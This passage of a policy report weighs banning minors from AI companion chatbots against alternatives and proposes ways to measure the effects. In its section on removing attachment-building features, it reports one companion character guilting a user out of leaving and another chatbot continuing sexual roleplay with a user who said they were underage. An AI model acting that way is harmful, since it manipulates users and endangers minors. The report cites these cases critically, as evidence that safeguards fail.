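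In the only experiment on giving notice, Kim and colleagues ended people's immersive interactions with an AI either suddenly or after a warning. According to Do and colleagues, those who were warned felt less loss, especially if they were more attached. This supports giving notice, but the result may not carry over to someone who has confided in the same character for a year, and it does not show how much notice is enough.

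The case for tapering is less direct. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that human losses are often softened, for example by an illness beforehand or a gradual loss of contact, and argues that the retirement of a chatbot is not. That is too sweeping, since Do and colleagues found adequate notice in 10 of their 30 cases and Character.AI reduced its limits in stages. But Character.AI has published no evidence on whether the stages helped.

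Users' control over how a companion relationship ends may matter as much as how quickly it ends. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied posts about lost companions in five Reddit communities. People who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, though they may also have been readier to leave. Those who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to undo it. Bringing GPT-4o back gave users more time, but it may also have led them to expect another reversal in February.

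### Alternatives to a ban

Companies have several less drastic options, and can combine them:

| Restriction | Whom it affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction and a teenage version | Anyone the software takes for a minor | It misses some minors and restricts some adults |
| Routing sensitive chats to another model | Anyone who seems distressed | It interrupts people when they are confiding |
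| Daily time limits | Heavy users | Harm can still occur within the limit |
| Gradual withdrawal | Existing users, for a few weeks | It prolongs any harm the chatbot is causing |
| Changing how the chatbot behaves | All its users, or all minors | It works only if the model complies |

A ban also depends on age prediction, so its main difficulty remains. Suppose Character.AI's software correctly identified 80% of its 2 million minors and mistook 2% of its 18 million adults for minors. It would miss 400,000 minors and restrict 360,000 adults. Character.AI lets adults mistaken for minors prove their age through an outside company, Persona, for example with an identity document. But one user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues left a platform rather than let it verify their face. Megan Garcia, the Florida boy's mother, said the company's age checks meant nothing unless it explained how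 they would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

Routing works without knowing the user's age. In late September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This leaves most conversations unchanged and moves the riskiest ones to a safer model. But some users complained that it broke off established conversations, and users who dislike the switch may learn to hide their distress. Routing is also poorly suited to detecting dependence. Berkane and colleagues point out that a teenager complaining about a friend looks like any other user, even if they do so every night.

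Time limits address dependence more directly. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* cites reports of teenagers using Character.AI for up to seven hours a day. A two-hour limit would cut seven hours of use by five without ending the relationship, and it would not affect a teenager who chats for 30 minutes. Character.AI used such a limit as a step towards the ban, but a company could keep one permanently.

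A company can also remove the features that create the attachment. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) recommends that chatbots for teenagers not engage in romance, claim to be the only one who understands the user, or discourage the user from leaving. Namvarpour and colleagues found a character that discouraged leaving by acting upset when the user planned to be away. They also describe a chatbot that continued a sexual roleplay after the user said they were underage, so a company cannot assume that its rules will work.

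### The case for banning minors anyway

Minors' distress at losing a companion does not show that they should have kept it, because people can grieve for something that was harming them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who saw users' attachment to GPT-4o as a safety concern in itself. But the grief in the survey of Replika users does not prove harm either, since people also grieve for pets.

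A better argument for a ban is that most of the distress happens once, to teenagers who are already attached, while the benefits recur as each new group of 13-year-olds never forms the attachment. In a survey from spring 2025 cited by Robb, 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, so delaying a ban would leave more of them with a companion to lose. If open-ended chat causes even a modest amount of lasting harm, a few bad weeks for current users could be worth it.

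The ban's greatest weakness is that teenagers can switch to other apps. Suppose a smaller app is three times as dangerous as Character.AI, and that teenagers who give up chatbots face no danger from them. The ban then reduces total harm only if fewer than a third of the teenagers it removes switch to the smaller app. If many of them were getting real support from Character.AI, the ban also has to prevent enough harm to outweigh that loss. Rules that covered every companion app would reduce this problem, though they would not stop teenagers from lying about their age.

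A ban on open-ended companion chat for minors is defensible on present evidence, because companies have not shown that their safeguards work and the measured distress from losing access was small on average. The same evidence supports giving users notice, letting them keep their conversations and providing another source of support. It does not justify removing adults' companions without warning.

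### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could learn most by comparing users just under and just over the age limit, who are much alike except that 17-year-olds lose open-ended chat. With users' consent, researchers could compare self-harm, psychiatric admissions and sleep in the two groups, before and after the ban. Data from before the ban would help them account for other changes at 18, such as leaving school. If 0.5% of users needed emergency care for self-harm in a year, researchers would need about 70,000 people in each group to detect a 20% fall in that rate.

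Anyone evaluating a ban would have to follow everyone who lost access, including those who moved to another app or lied about their age. The ban is working if serious harm falls across the whole group over a year or more, counting any rise in the first weeks. If harm falls only among those who gave up chatbots and rises by more among those who moved to another app, the ban has backfired.

A company could compare sudden and gradual endings by randomly assigning existing users to different withdrawal schedules, with crisis support for everyone. OpenAI, for example, could have tested two weeks' notice against two months' when it retired GPT-4o. Character.AI started its ban in the United States before extending it to other countries, which gives researchers a rough comparison, but teenagers everywhere heard the news at the same time. To learn whether a ban is better than its alternatives, a company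 would also have to compare it with a permanent time limit and measure the health of teenagers in both groups rather than their complaints.
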